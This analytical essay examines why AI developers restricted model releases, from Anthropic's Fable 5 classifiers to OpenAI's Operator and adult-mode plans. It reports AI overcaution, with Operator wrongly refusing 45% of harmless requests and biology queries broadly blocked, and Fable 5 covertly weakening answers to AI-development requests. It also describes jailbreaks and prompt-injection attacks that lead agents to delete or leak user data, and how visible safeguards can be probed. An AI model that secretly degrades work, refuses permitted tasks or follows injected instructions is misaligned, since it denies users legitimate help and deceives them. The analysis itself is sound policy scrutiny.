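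A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for the Glasswing partners, but it has different safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 routes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 runs with some of these safeguards lifted.

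The two statements look contradictory, and the quick change understandably made people suspicious. Anthropic could hardly have invented the safeguards in seven days, and by its own later account it did not. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on June 12, says that the company spent the weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations, for thousands of hours in total. Testers were therefore very probably attacking those safeguards when Anthropic told the public that it had not yet developed what was needed.

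The two statements could both be true. On June 2 Anthropic described the challenge as making safeguards "both strong and precise enough", because defenders and attackers ask for much the same things. With Fable 5, it gave up some of the precision. Anthropic said in its launch post that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The public got a Mythos-class model without most of its cyber abilities, and hundreds of thousands of defenders who might want those abilities still lacked them. On this reading, Anthropic still hadn't solved the problem by June 9, but had found a way to sell the model without most of those abilities. Anthropic would have been more candid if it had mentioned on June 2 that such a release was days away.

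Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, attributed the timing very largely to greater confidence in the safeguards, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026).

Capacity still mattered. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, double its rates for Opus 4.8. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported that subscribers could use the model within their plans until June 22, after which they would have to pay for usage separately. Anthropic planned to return it to the plans once it had enough capacity. It openly attributed this restriction to capacity and gave no safety reason for it.

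The US government disrupted the plan on June 12 by applying export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards, and argued that the example it had seen exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

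Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the end of the controls to June 30, and customers regained access the next day. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for jailbreak severity. These nineteen days belong in the record as a separate restriction that Anthropic did not impose, and they show neither that it lacked computers nor that it had chosen to be cautious.

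After the return, Anthropic kept postponing the end of subscription access, from July 7 to July 12 and then to July 19 (Noqta, 2026). An Anthropic engineer said the model would rejoin standard plans when "capacity allows" (Android Authority, 2026). From July 20, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its more expensive Max and Team Premium plans, for up to half of a user's limits, while people on cheaper plans still had to buy credits. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thought Anthropic had made the original plan because it was worried about computing capacity, and that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made the plan untenable. He wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training as a result.

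A shortage of serving capacity is partly a decision about priorities. A developer that says it cannot serve a model may have enough chips but prefer to use them to train its next model. A strong competitor can lead the developer to reverse that decision within weeks.

### Danger, shortage or publicity

The case for believing Anthropic's explanation starts with what the model could do. A tool that finds unknown flaws in widely used software gives attackers an advantage until the software's makers fix them, and a few months' head start for defenders can prevent real damage. Anthropic chose partners whose software many others depend on, limited them by contract to cybersecurity work, and said that a missing safeguard was the obstacle to wider release. It released the model's successor once it had a safeguard it trusted.

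The choice of partners is good evidence for this account. A chip shortage would explain why Anthropic admitted few customers, but not why it chose maintainers of critical software or barred them from using the model to write marketing copy. If capacity had been the only concern, Anthropic could have sold the model to anyone at a price high enough to keep demand down. It did something similar in June, when it announced that subscribers would soon have to pay separately for Fable 5.

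Those who suspected a shortage also had a serious case. Anthropic was already limiting customers' usage at busy hours when it announced Mythos Preview at five times the price of Opus 4.6. If price tracks computing work and half of all the tokens its customers used had moved from Opus to Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have needed three times as much computing power to serve the same customers. The same shift to Fable 5, which was priced at twice the rate of Opus, would have required only one and a half times the original amount. On these rough assumptions, a general release in April would have been far harder than one in June, however good the safeguards were.

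The limited rollout of Mythos, though popular as evidence of a computing shortage, should not be used that way here, because explaining the rollout by the shortage would then be circular. Nolan's April article mentions the rollout alongside Claude's outages and usage caps, while noting Anthropic's security explanation. The outages and caps alone show that Anthropic was short of capacity, but not that it would have released Mythos Preview if it had had more.

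The restriction ended for most users on June 9, when the safeguards arrived, but too much else had changed since April for the release to serve as a test.

| | April 7 | June 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos Preview, for about 50 partners | Fable 5, for the public; Mythos 5, for vetted partners |
| Safeguards | None that Anthropic thought sufficient for general release | Fable 5 passes risky requests to Opus 4.8 |
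| Price per million input/output tokens | $25/$125 | $10/$50 for both models |
| Capacity | Stretched that month, with more expected in the coming months | Enough to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for two weeks |
| Protection against copying | Only vetted partners had access | Fable 5 also diverts requests that look like attempts to copy the model |

A company would have released the model around then whether it was waiting for safeguards or for cheaper operation, so the dates cannot show which change was decisive. The lower price may mean that Anthropic had made the model cheaper to run, found more efficient hardware, or accepted a smaller profit. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 also may not cost the same to run, since Mythos 5 is an upgrade.

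Comparing two products on the same day is more useful. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model and a price, so there is no reason to think one needs many more chips than the other. Yet anyone could buy Fable 5, while only vetted partners could use Mythos 5. They differ in their safeguards, so a shortage of computers cannot explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5 restricted.

The arrangement has lasted. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 was generally available while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still cites the risks of making such capable models generally available. Fear of legal liability or another government order could also keep the less restricted version off the market, but both fears depend on the danger being real or at least widely believed to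 be real.

This is strong evidence about Anthropic's policy from June onwards. It is weaker evidence about April, when there was no filtered version on sale to compare. A company may restrict one model because it lacks chips and the next because it fears misuse. Still, it would be an odd coincidence if Anthropic had invented a danger in April to hide a chip shortage, then found in June that the danger was serious enough to justify turning away paying customers.

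The restriction may also have been a form of advertising. *Release tension* opens by remarking that exclusivity is a powerful marketing tool, and describes an Asian bank whose board called in its chief executive to explain how it too could join Project Glasswing. The treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve summoned America's largest banks to discuss the risks. Few advertising campaigns attract that much attention, and Anthropic had investors to impress. In April Nolan reported its value as $380 billion. Bove reports that a funding round in May valued it at $965 billion, and that it filed confidentially for a share offering about a week before Fable 5 came out.

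The same article identifies two less obvious commercial advantages of restricting access. It prevents rivals from distilling the model, which means training a weaker model on its answers. It also hampers companies that build programming tools on other firms' models, and may push customers towards Anthropic's own Claude Code. Fear of distillation fits the dates about as well as fear of cyberattacks does, because Anthropic's safeguards of June 9 protected its business as well as the public. Fable 5 diverts requests that look like distillation, among others, to Opus 4.8.

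The commercial advantages probably made it easier for Anthropic to decide to restrict the model, but nothing in the public evidence shows that they would have been enough to produce that decision. Anthropic could have had much of the publicity by announcing the same abilities and selling the model a few weeks later. A campaign aimed at investors does not require turning away revenue from Mythos 5 months after the excitement has passed. Fear of distillation explains why a company would vet its customers, but not why it would forbid them to use the model for anything except cybersecurity.

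Amodei later presented the delay as a sacrifice. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported an October 21 post in which Amodei said Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February and held back general availability until stronger cyber safeguards were in place in June. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. In the headline, this became holding Mythos back "for four months for safety".

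That is too generous. According to the system card, Anthropic's staff began using an early version on February 24, 105 days before the release of Fable 5. The first 42 days came before the announcement, and any developer would have needed some of them for testing and preparation, so the other 63 are the better measure of the delay. How much Anthropic gave up by waiting depends on whether it could have served the model to many customers, which is disputed. If it could not, it lost less by withholding the model.

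The most defensible account of the April restriction is that Anthropic had two reasons for it, the model's danger and a shortage of capacity. The danger was probably enough by itself, since Anthropic kept restricting Mythos 5 when capacity no longer explained the restriction. The shortage may also have been enough to prevent a full release, but Anthropic's denial conflicts with the Financial Times' sources, and no outsider has the figures to decide between them. The most helpful evidence would be an estimate, made inside Anthropic before April 7, of how many customers it could have served with Mythos Preview and at what price.

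### Sora: ten months between preview and release

OpenAI's video generator Sora had a longer delay two years earlier. OpenAI showed it to the public on February 15, 2024, and gave access to red teamers and some artists and film-makers. The company said it would take several safety steps before putting Sora into its products. It released a version to paying ChatGPT subscribers on December 9.

By then OpenAI had acknowledged other obstacles. In October its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, answered a Reddit question about the delay by saying that the company still had to improve the model, deal with safety and impersonation, and increase its computing power. His answer is more useful than most because it gives both capability limits and safety work as reasons for the delay.

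The launch supported Weil's account. OpenAI released a new version, Sora Turbo, which it described as significantly faster than the one it had shown in February, but heavy demand on the first day still forced the company to suspend new sign-ups. The February model would therefore almost certainly have been too slow to offer to millions of subscribers, whatever the safety tests had found.

OpenAI also limited uploads of pictures of real people at launch while it worked on protection against deepfakes. More computers would have let it reopen sign-ups, but they would not have made it safer to let strangers animate a photograph of someone's face. The ten-month wait therefore had both causes. Of the two restrictions that remained in December, the closed sign-ups reflected a capability limit, and the limit on uploads was a safety measure.

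## Check whether the needed safeguard existed

When OpenAI limited uploads of real people's pictures to Sora, it had no dependable way to tell harmless uploads from those that would be used to make deepfakes. A developer in that position can block everything that resembles harmful use, or leave the product open and accept some harm. If it blocks, it will also stop many harmless uses, and critics will suspect another motive. An outsider should therefore ask what the developer would have needed to detect to block less, and whether it could detect that at the time.

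### Why an imprecise classifier leads to a broad ban

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. The developer has a classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the 999,000 harmless ones. It catches 950 harmful requests, misses 50, and flags 19,980 harmless ones. Only about 4.5% of the 20,930 flagged requests are harmful, so the developer stops about 21 harmless requests for every harmful one.

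This happens because misuse is rare. If half of all requests were harmful, about 98% of the requests that the same classifier flagged would be harmful.

A classifier usually gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off score at which blocking starts. A developer worried about biological weapons may decide that 50 misses are too many and lower the cut-off. The classifier will then catch more harmful requests but also flag more harmless ones. The table adds invented figures for a stricter cut-off and for a better classifier.

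| | Harmful requests caught (of 1,000) | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful share of flagged requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier: catches 95%, 2% false positives | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| Same classifier, stricter cut-off: catches 99%, 10% false positives | 990 | 99,900 | 1.0% |
| Better classifier: catches 99%, 0.5% false positives | 990 | 4,995 | 16.5% |

A developer that insists on catching 99% of harmful requests must flag about 100,000 requests with the original classifier and about 6,000 with the better one. Its customers would see blocks fall by 94% and might conclude that it had relaxed its principles, although its standard had not changed.

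Blocks can also fall without any improvement in the classifier. If the developer kept the original classifier and went back from the strict cut-off to the looser one, it would flag 79% fewer requests but let through 40 more harmful ones. When a company announces fewer blocks, outsiders therefore also need to know how much harmful use now gets through.

The easiest classifier to build is one that recognises a topic. Recognising that a question is about biology is much simpler than recognising that the answer would help someone make a weapon, and rewording the question is less likely to hide the topic. A developer in a hurry may therefore block a whole subject. The developer can tolerate more false positives if flagged users get a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal.

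### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic did both of these things with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and it told users each time a classifier passed their request to the weaker Opus 4.8. In its launch post, Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was far better for users than an outright refusal. It reported that the safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

That figure includes requests that Anthropic was right to flag, and one session can contain many requests, so it is not a false-positive rate. The average also hides large differences between users. Someone drafting contracts might never trigger the safeguards, while a biologist would trigger them constantly, because Anthropic passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) confirms that the company deliberately launched the model with almost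 all biology queries blocked.

People testing the model ran into the same blocks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks diverted to it. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the gap does not measure exactly what users lost.

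Anthropic wrote in its launch post that it hoped to narrow its "overly broad safeguards" as soon as possible. It explained in the system card that the classifiers still needed work on precision because it had prioritized their robustness and coverage in order to launch sooner. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company expected to divert fewer harmless requests as testing continued. Anthropic gave no target or date, but anyone reading these statements in June could have predicted that the restriction would loosen.

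The tests Anthropic described fit this account, since they suggest the classifier caught a great deal but was poor at letting harmless requests through. The company paid outside hackers to look for weaknesses, and in over 1,000 hours they didn't find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute did make progress towards one in a short initial test.

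Anthropic also had a reason to block some harmless requests even with a good classifier. In its June 30 post on the model's return, Anthropic described a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway, and said that Fable 5's margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past a classifier. If the blocked requests closest to the boundary are harmless, an attacker gains very little from these jailbreaks.

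Anthropic says this happened with the jailbreak behind June's export controls. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but, the company admitted, also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The ban widened that month because a government was worried, although Anthropic thought the behaviour posed little danger.

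### The limit that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a restriction on work that could help build frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or systems for training a model across many computers. Willison (2026), in *13 posts tagged “claude-mythos”*, preserved the original passage from the system card. Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers to these requests less effective without telling the user, rather than pass the requests to another model. It could do this, for example, by altering the prompt or using steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

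In a million requests, 0.03% is 300. Even if all 300 had been mistakes, the false-positive rate would have been about 0.03%, far below the 2% in the invented example. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many relevant requests the classifier missed.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, who said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. The day after the launch, Anthropic backed down, apologised, and said that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 from that week.

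Anthropic then explained why it had hidden the limit, in a statement that Willison reproduced. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and ship it quickly "with very few false positives".

The technical argument is sound. A user who sees a request go to Opus 4.8 knows that the classifier caught it, and can reword the request until it gets through. To withstand such attempts, the developer needs a wide margin around the requests it wants to block. If the user just gets a disappointing answer, they can't tell whether the classifier caught the request or the model did badly, so they can't easily search for a gap. Secrecy made up for the classifier's lack of robustness, which allowed Anthropic to use a narrow one.

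But the argument does not show that the company had to hide the limit. Anthropic promised a visible version within days, and warned Goldman that users might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers. It could probably have launched with a visible, broader safeguard, as it had in biology. Secrecy reduced the number of mistakes but made each one worse. A biologist whose harmless question goes to Opus 4.8 can take it elsewhere, whereas a programmer who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it. Customers also can't report false positives they can't see.

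Anthropic no longer diverts requests about frontier AI development secretly, but it still diverts them, and its reasons have little to do with the quality of its classifiers. In the revised system card, it says it worries about speeding up other developers who may build equally risky systems without adequate safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe that risk is. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported two more reasons in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*: Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models, and the company did not want to help America's adversaries improve their chips.

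A perfect classifier would let through harmless requests close to the ones this restriction targets, but the restriction itself would remain. The lack of such a classifier explains why the restriction was hidden, but the restriction itself needs a separate justification.

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, disputed that defence in a post that Goldman quoted. He argued that a laboratory that wants to slow AI development should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. He said Anthropic was doing the opposite, which would both advance the frontier and increase its own power. This is a strong objection if the aim is to slow the whole field. Anthropic's stated aim is narrower and concerns developers with weaker safeguards, but Anthropic decides whose safeguards are weaker and gains commercially when it decides against a competitor.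 DeepLearning.AI made the commercial point in *Behold Mythos!* by asking readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build programs that competed with its own.

### How the blocks became narrower

Anthropic's August update to the biology classifier is the closest real counterpart to the better classifier in the table. The company rewrote the classifier's "constitution", its written rules about which requests to block, to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology requests went to a weaker model about 85% less often. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms or study biology at school.

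Anthropic kept the research it considered most dangerous off limits, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it seems to have applied the same principle with a better tool. It said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research with both good and bad uses. It did not say how often the classifier missed such requests before and after the change, so outsiders cannot rule out that part of the 85% came from a looser cut-off.

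In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic also changed what it allowed. Its *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in its programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic attributed this partly to more precise safeguards and partly to a new rule that let customers use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. On June 30, it had given finding vulnerabilities as an example of the ambiguous requests it meant to block.

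Elsewhere in the September post, Anthropic described the improvement as 60% fewer false positives. That wording makes a rule change sound like better accuracy. If a developer decides that a kind of request is acceptable, every earlier block on it becomes a false positive.

There were good reasons for the new rule. Defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them, and Anthropic had already shown that weaker models on the market could find the ones in Amazon's report. There was also commercial pressure. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

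In November, Anthropic reported another drop in blocks. Early tests of Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The company said the safeguards were as robust as before. Fable 5.2 still blocked penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit writing, and most biology research.

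More precise classifiers may never unblock most of that research, because the same request can come from a scientist or an attacker. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Even a perfect reading of a request about such a toxin would not reveal what the person intended to do with the answer.

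The missing tool for these requests is a way to establish who is asking. Anthropic has started to build one by vetting applicants for its Life Sciences and Cyber Verification Programs. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company invites organisations doing beneficial work in either field to apply for Mythos. The lack of an identity check had already hurt Anthropic badly in June, when the export controls took effect.

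### ChatGPT's adult content and age prediction

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with age. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults from December. In the post, quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT*, he said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive because of concerns about mental health. He said the company could now safely relax most of the restrictions because it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had "new tools".

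Altman did not name the tools in that passage, but OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it was building a system to predict whether a user was over or under 18. OpenAI had therefore publicly identified the missing safeguard before finishing it. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban predicted that parents would not trust the system.

December passed without the new feature. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, reported that age prediction began to reach ChatGPT's consumer plans on January 20, but the restriction on erotica stayed. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported in March that this was partly because the system had mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so a 12% error rate would misclassify about 12 million of them as adults.

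The Next Web (2026) gave a lower figure of about 10%, which it interpreted as one in ten users being misclassified. That is a different error rate, because it also counts adults mistaken for children. Wrongly refusing erotica to an adult is an inconvenience, so the share of minors who get through matters more for this feature.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has also used this technology to automatically place users it estimates to be under 18 in a more protective version of ChatGPT, as described in its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. A 12% error rate would be much less serious here, because a teenager whom the system missed would get ordinary ChatGPT, just as they would without age prediction. In adult mode, the same mistake would give a child access to sexual content, so whether a safeguard is good enough depends on what the developer wants to permit with it.

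The errors are easy to understand given the evidence the system uses. OpenAI looks at the topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how and how often they use it, and the age of the account, according to IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026). A nurse who uses ChatGPT during night shifts could look much like a fifteen-year-old who uses it when they can't sleep. An adult the system mistakes for a teenager can prove their age to an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie or an identity document.

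That arrangement raises a doubt about OpenAI's explanation. If Persona can check the age of adults who complain, OpenAI could have sent everyone who wanted erotica through the same check. Many people would refuse to show their face or passport, and some teenagers would borrow an older sibling's document. Still, a stricter tool existed, although OpenAI lacked one that was accurate and asked nothing of most users.

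Better age prediction would also have left other objections unanswered. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed adult mode, and that one member had warned of a "sexy suicide coach". According to Android Authority, staff were concerned about unhealthy attachments to AI systems as well as about children. Adults can form such attachments too, so checking users' ages would not prevent them.

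OpenAI's public reasons shifted in the same way. Early in March it explained a delay by saying it had higher priorities. Later that month it told the Financial Times that it had put the feature on hold indefinitely and wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The condition for launch had changed from a tool for estimating age to evidence about the product's effects on people. On September 6, 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content and that OpenAI had no launch date.

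Taken literally, Altman's October announcement meant that the restriction would end once OpenAI had a working age check. It now seems more likely that age prediction was the obstacle OpenAI found easiest to name, and that the company had underestimated the others. The evidence does not suggest that OpenAI invented the age problem, since a 12% error rate is a good reason to wait.

### DALL·E 2's ban on editing faces

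In 2022 OpenAI lifted a comparable restriction within months. Its image generator DALL·E 2 let users upload a picture and have the program repaint part of it, but that summer OpenAI rejected uploads containing realistic faces. When it opened the product to a wider group in July, it said it rejected these uploads to reduce the risk of deceptive images. It did not say that a particular tool was missing, or what would end the ban.

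On September 19, OpenAI told users that they could upload and edit faces again. It credited improvements to its safety system, including better filters for sexual, political and violent content and new ways to detect misuse. It also mentioned uses the ban had prevented, such as trying hairstyles or helping a surgeon's patients picture the result of an operation.

The ban had required only a program that could recognise a face, which computers could already do easily. To allow the surgeon's pictures and still stop a fake nude, OpenAI needed to recognise what a user was doing to the face. This supports its explanation that better filters made the difference. However, OpenAI did not name the tool until it announced having it, and it published no error rates to show how much the filters had improved. Competition may also have contributed. Stable Diffusion, a rival image generator, had become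 freely available in August, and people could run it on their own computers without OpenAI's restrictions.

OpenAI continued to forbid users from uploading pictures of people without their consent. A filter cannot detect from a photograph whether the person in it consented, so the company still relied on users to follow that rule.

### Claude for Chrome and a published failure rate

Anthropic was more specific about the missing safeguard when it introduced Claude for Chrome in August 2025. This browser extension lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for its user, which exposes it to prompt injection. Anthropic gave these attacks as its reason for starting with only 1,000 subscribers to its expensive Max plan.

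Anthropic also published results from 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios, such as an email containing hidden instructions to delete the user's messages. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% with them. Anthropic said it wanted to get such figures much closer to zero before making the extension widely available.

In November it opened the extension to all Max subscribers and reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and better defences had cut the attack success rate to about 1%. It extended access to its other paid plans in December. Of the products discussed here, this one has the clearest record of a developer naming the missing safeguard, measuring it, and widening access as the results improved.

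Even so, Anthropic had not said in August how low the rate had to be, so it could decide later what was good enough. The November test also used a different method, with a simulated attacker that adapted its attempts, so the 11.2% and 1% figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic warned that 1% was still a meaningful risk. If hidden instructions reached 10,000 people's browser agents and worked 1% of the time, 100 people would be victims.

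## Check whether the system was reliable enough: agents that spend money and cars that drive themselves

Agents also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them, such as buying the wrong thing or writing to the wrong person. An agent that does this often is both a poor product and a dangerous one. Andrea Baronchelli compared GPT-6.1 Astra to a car with unreliable brakes, which has the same two faults. A developer that restricts such a system can truthfully give either reason, as Anthropic did when it called AI too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

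An outsider can use published error rates to estimate how much harm the system would do without the restriction, and to check whether the restriction targets that harm. OpenAI published such rates for its first web-browsing agent in January 2025, and it has since made several changes to what its agents may do.

### Operator's thirteen mistakes

OpenAI released its Operator agent on January 23, 2025 to subscribers of its expensive Pro plan in the United States. Operator used a web browser by looking at the screen, clicking, scrolling and typing. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI tested the model on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. A user could have fixed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly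 severe: the model sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed labels from a batch of emails by mistake, ordered the wrong item in a food delivery, and put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication.

OpenAI set Operator's restrictions by asking how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could reverse it. In OpenAI's example, buying the wrong pair of shoes would annoy the user, so Operator had to ask the user for confirmation before completing a purchase. Trading stocks was too risky even with confirmation, so OpenAI had Operator refuse. It also trained Operator to decline banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as whether to hire a job applicant.

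OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes two further limits. Operator handed the browser back to the user to enter passwords and payment details. On sensitive sites such as email, it worked in "watch mode", which paused the task if the user stopped paying attention or left the page.

OpenAI reported that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have.

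At the tested rate, an Operator without safeguards would make roughly 130,000 mistakes in a million tasks, about 50,000 of them hard to reverse or possibly severe. If the 90% cut applies equally to trivial and serious mistakes, about 13,000 would remain, including 5,000 serious ones. The cut may be uneven, because confirmations might stop nearly every wrong purchase but few wrong dates in reminders, which users can easily overlook.

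The estimate also depends on how carefully people read what they approve. OpenAI did not explain in the card how it measured risk or how attentive it assumed users were. If Operator asks for confirmation 92% of the time, users must catch about 98% of the mistakes it shows them to cut risk by 90%. Someone approving their tenth grocery order of the month may not look that closely. The last row of the table shows the result if users catch half of those mistakes.

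| Per million tasks | Easily reversed mistakes | Hard to reverse or possibly severe |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 80,000 | 50,000 |
| OpenAI's 90% cut, applied evenly | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Operator asks 92% of the time and users catch half the mistakes | 43,200 | 27,000 |

A hundred tasks is also a small sample. Five serious mistakes in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 1.6% to 11%, so the 50,000 in the first row could be anywhere from 16,000 to 113,000. The figures are enough to show that Operator needed supervision, but not how much safer a later agent is unless the difference is large.

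### Which restrictions the figures support

An error rate supports a restriction if the restriction prevents the errors or makes them less harmful. Confirmations do this for shopping. Even with them, a million tasks might leave a few thousand people with the wrong dinner or shoes, but that is tolerable for an experimental product.

The same rate would be intolerable for bank transfers. Suppose 5,000 of a million transfers went to the wrong account, and the average transfer was $2,000. Users would have sent $10 million to strangers, and some users would never get their money back. OpenAI's example of a severe mistake was sending a large sum to the wrong party.

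In tests of whether Operator could acquire money and computing power by itself, it usually read long codes such as Bitcoin wallet addresses from the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and it often got characters wrong. OpenAI did not give this as its reason for having Operator refuse banking tasks. But an agent that makes such errors is a bad choice for typing account numbers, so the refusal would have been sensible even if nobody had tried to misuse Operator.

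Operator also made mistakes about which tasks to refuse. On artificial test cases, it declined 94% of the high-risk tasks it was supposed to decline. On one of OpenAI's standard tests, it wrongly refused 45% of harmless requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model OpenAI built it on. OpenAI said it had made the first release especially cautious.

The error rate is a much weaker explanation for why only American Pro subscribers could use Operator, since a wrong order is as likely on a cheap plan as on an expensive one. Limiting the number of users does reduce the total number of mistakes, and OpenAI reasonably said it wanted to watch a small group closely and strengthen the safeguards before a broader release. But a company short of computers would also have started with the customers who paid most, so we can't tell from the error rate whether the limit was due to safety or a lack of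 computers.

OpenAI promised wider access to Operator "once we are confident in its safety and usability at scale". This condition combines a safety standard with a product standard and gives no number for either. It still describes the problem fairly, since most of what made Operator unsafe also made it less useful.

OpenAI was more direct in March 2025, when it offered Operator's underlying model to selected software developers. In a note added to the system card, it reported that the model scored 38.1% on OSWorld, a test of using a computer's operating system, and was "not yet highly reliable" at such work. It recommended human oversight for that reason, so outsiders don't have to infer that a capability limit was behind the safety advice.

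### ChatGPT agent and its missing memory

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent, which could also write long research reports, run code and read a user's connected files. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested asking it to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients.

The new agent asked for confirmation about as reliably as Operator did. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. Operator scored 90.8% with its original model and 92.1% after OpenAI switched it to o3, a newer model. OpenAI said the 91.0% was an underestimate because of flaws in the test.

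The result was much better for the most important actions. ChatGPT agent asked every time before completing a financial transaction and 99.9% of the time before sending a high-stakes message. This is the most relevant evidence for letting it shop. But OpenAI did not report how many transactions it tested, and a perfect score is stronger evidence when it comes from more tests. An agent that asked in 50 out of 50 tests could still fail to ask up to about 6% of the time, compared with 0.06% for one that asked in 5,000 out of 5,000.

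In the card's part on mistakes, OpenAI reported how often the agent asked for approval but gave no new error count to compare with Operator's 13 in 100. Outsiders could therefore see that the check on purchases worked well in tests, but not whether the agent itself had become more accurate.

OpenAI still told the agent to refuse transfers between accounts. In tests, it refused such high-stakes financial tasks 89% of the time, compared with 92% for the original Operator and 98% for Operator with o3. The agent would probably have asked for confirmation before sending money, so a failure to refuse would not necessarily have led to a transfer. The rule stayed the same but the model became worse at following it, so an outsider who only compares lists of forbidden tasks will miss part of what changed.

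OpenAI added one new restriction by switching off the agent's access to ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about a user from earlier conversations. It did this because a prompt injection might get the agent to look up details about the user's health or finances and send them to an attacker.

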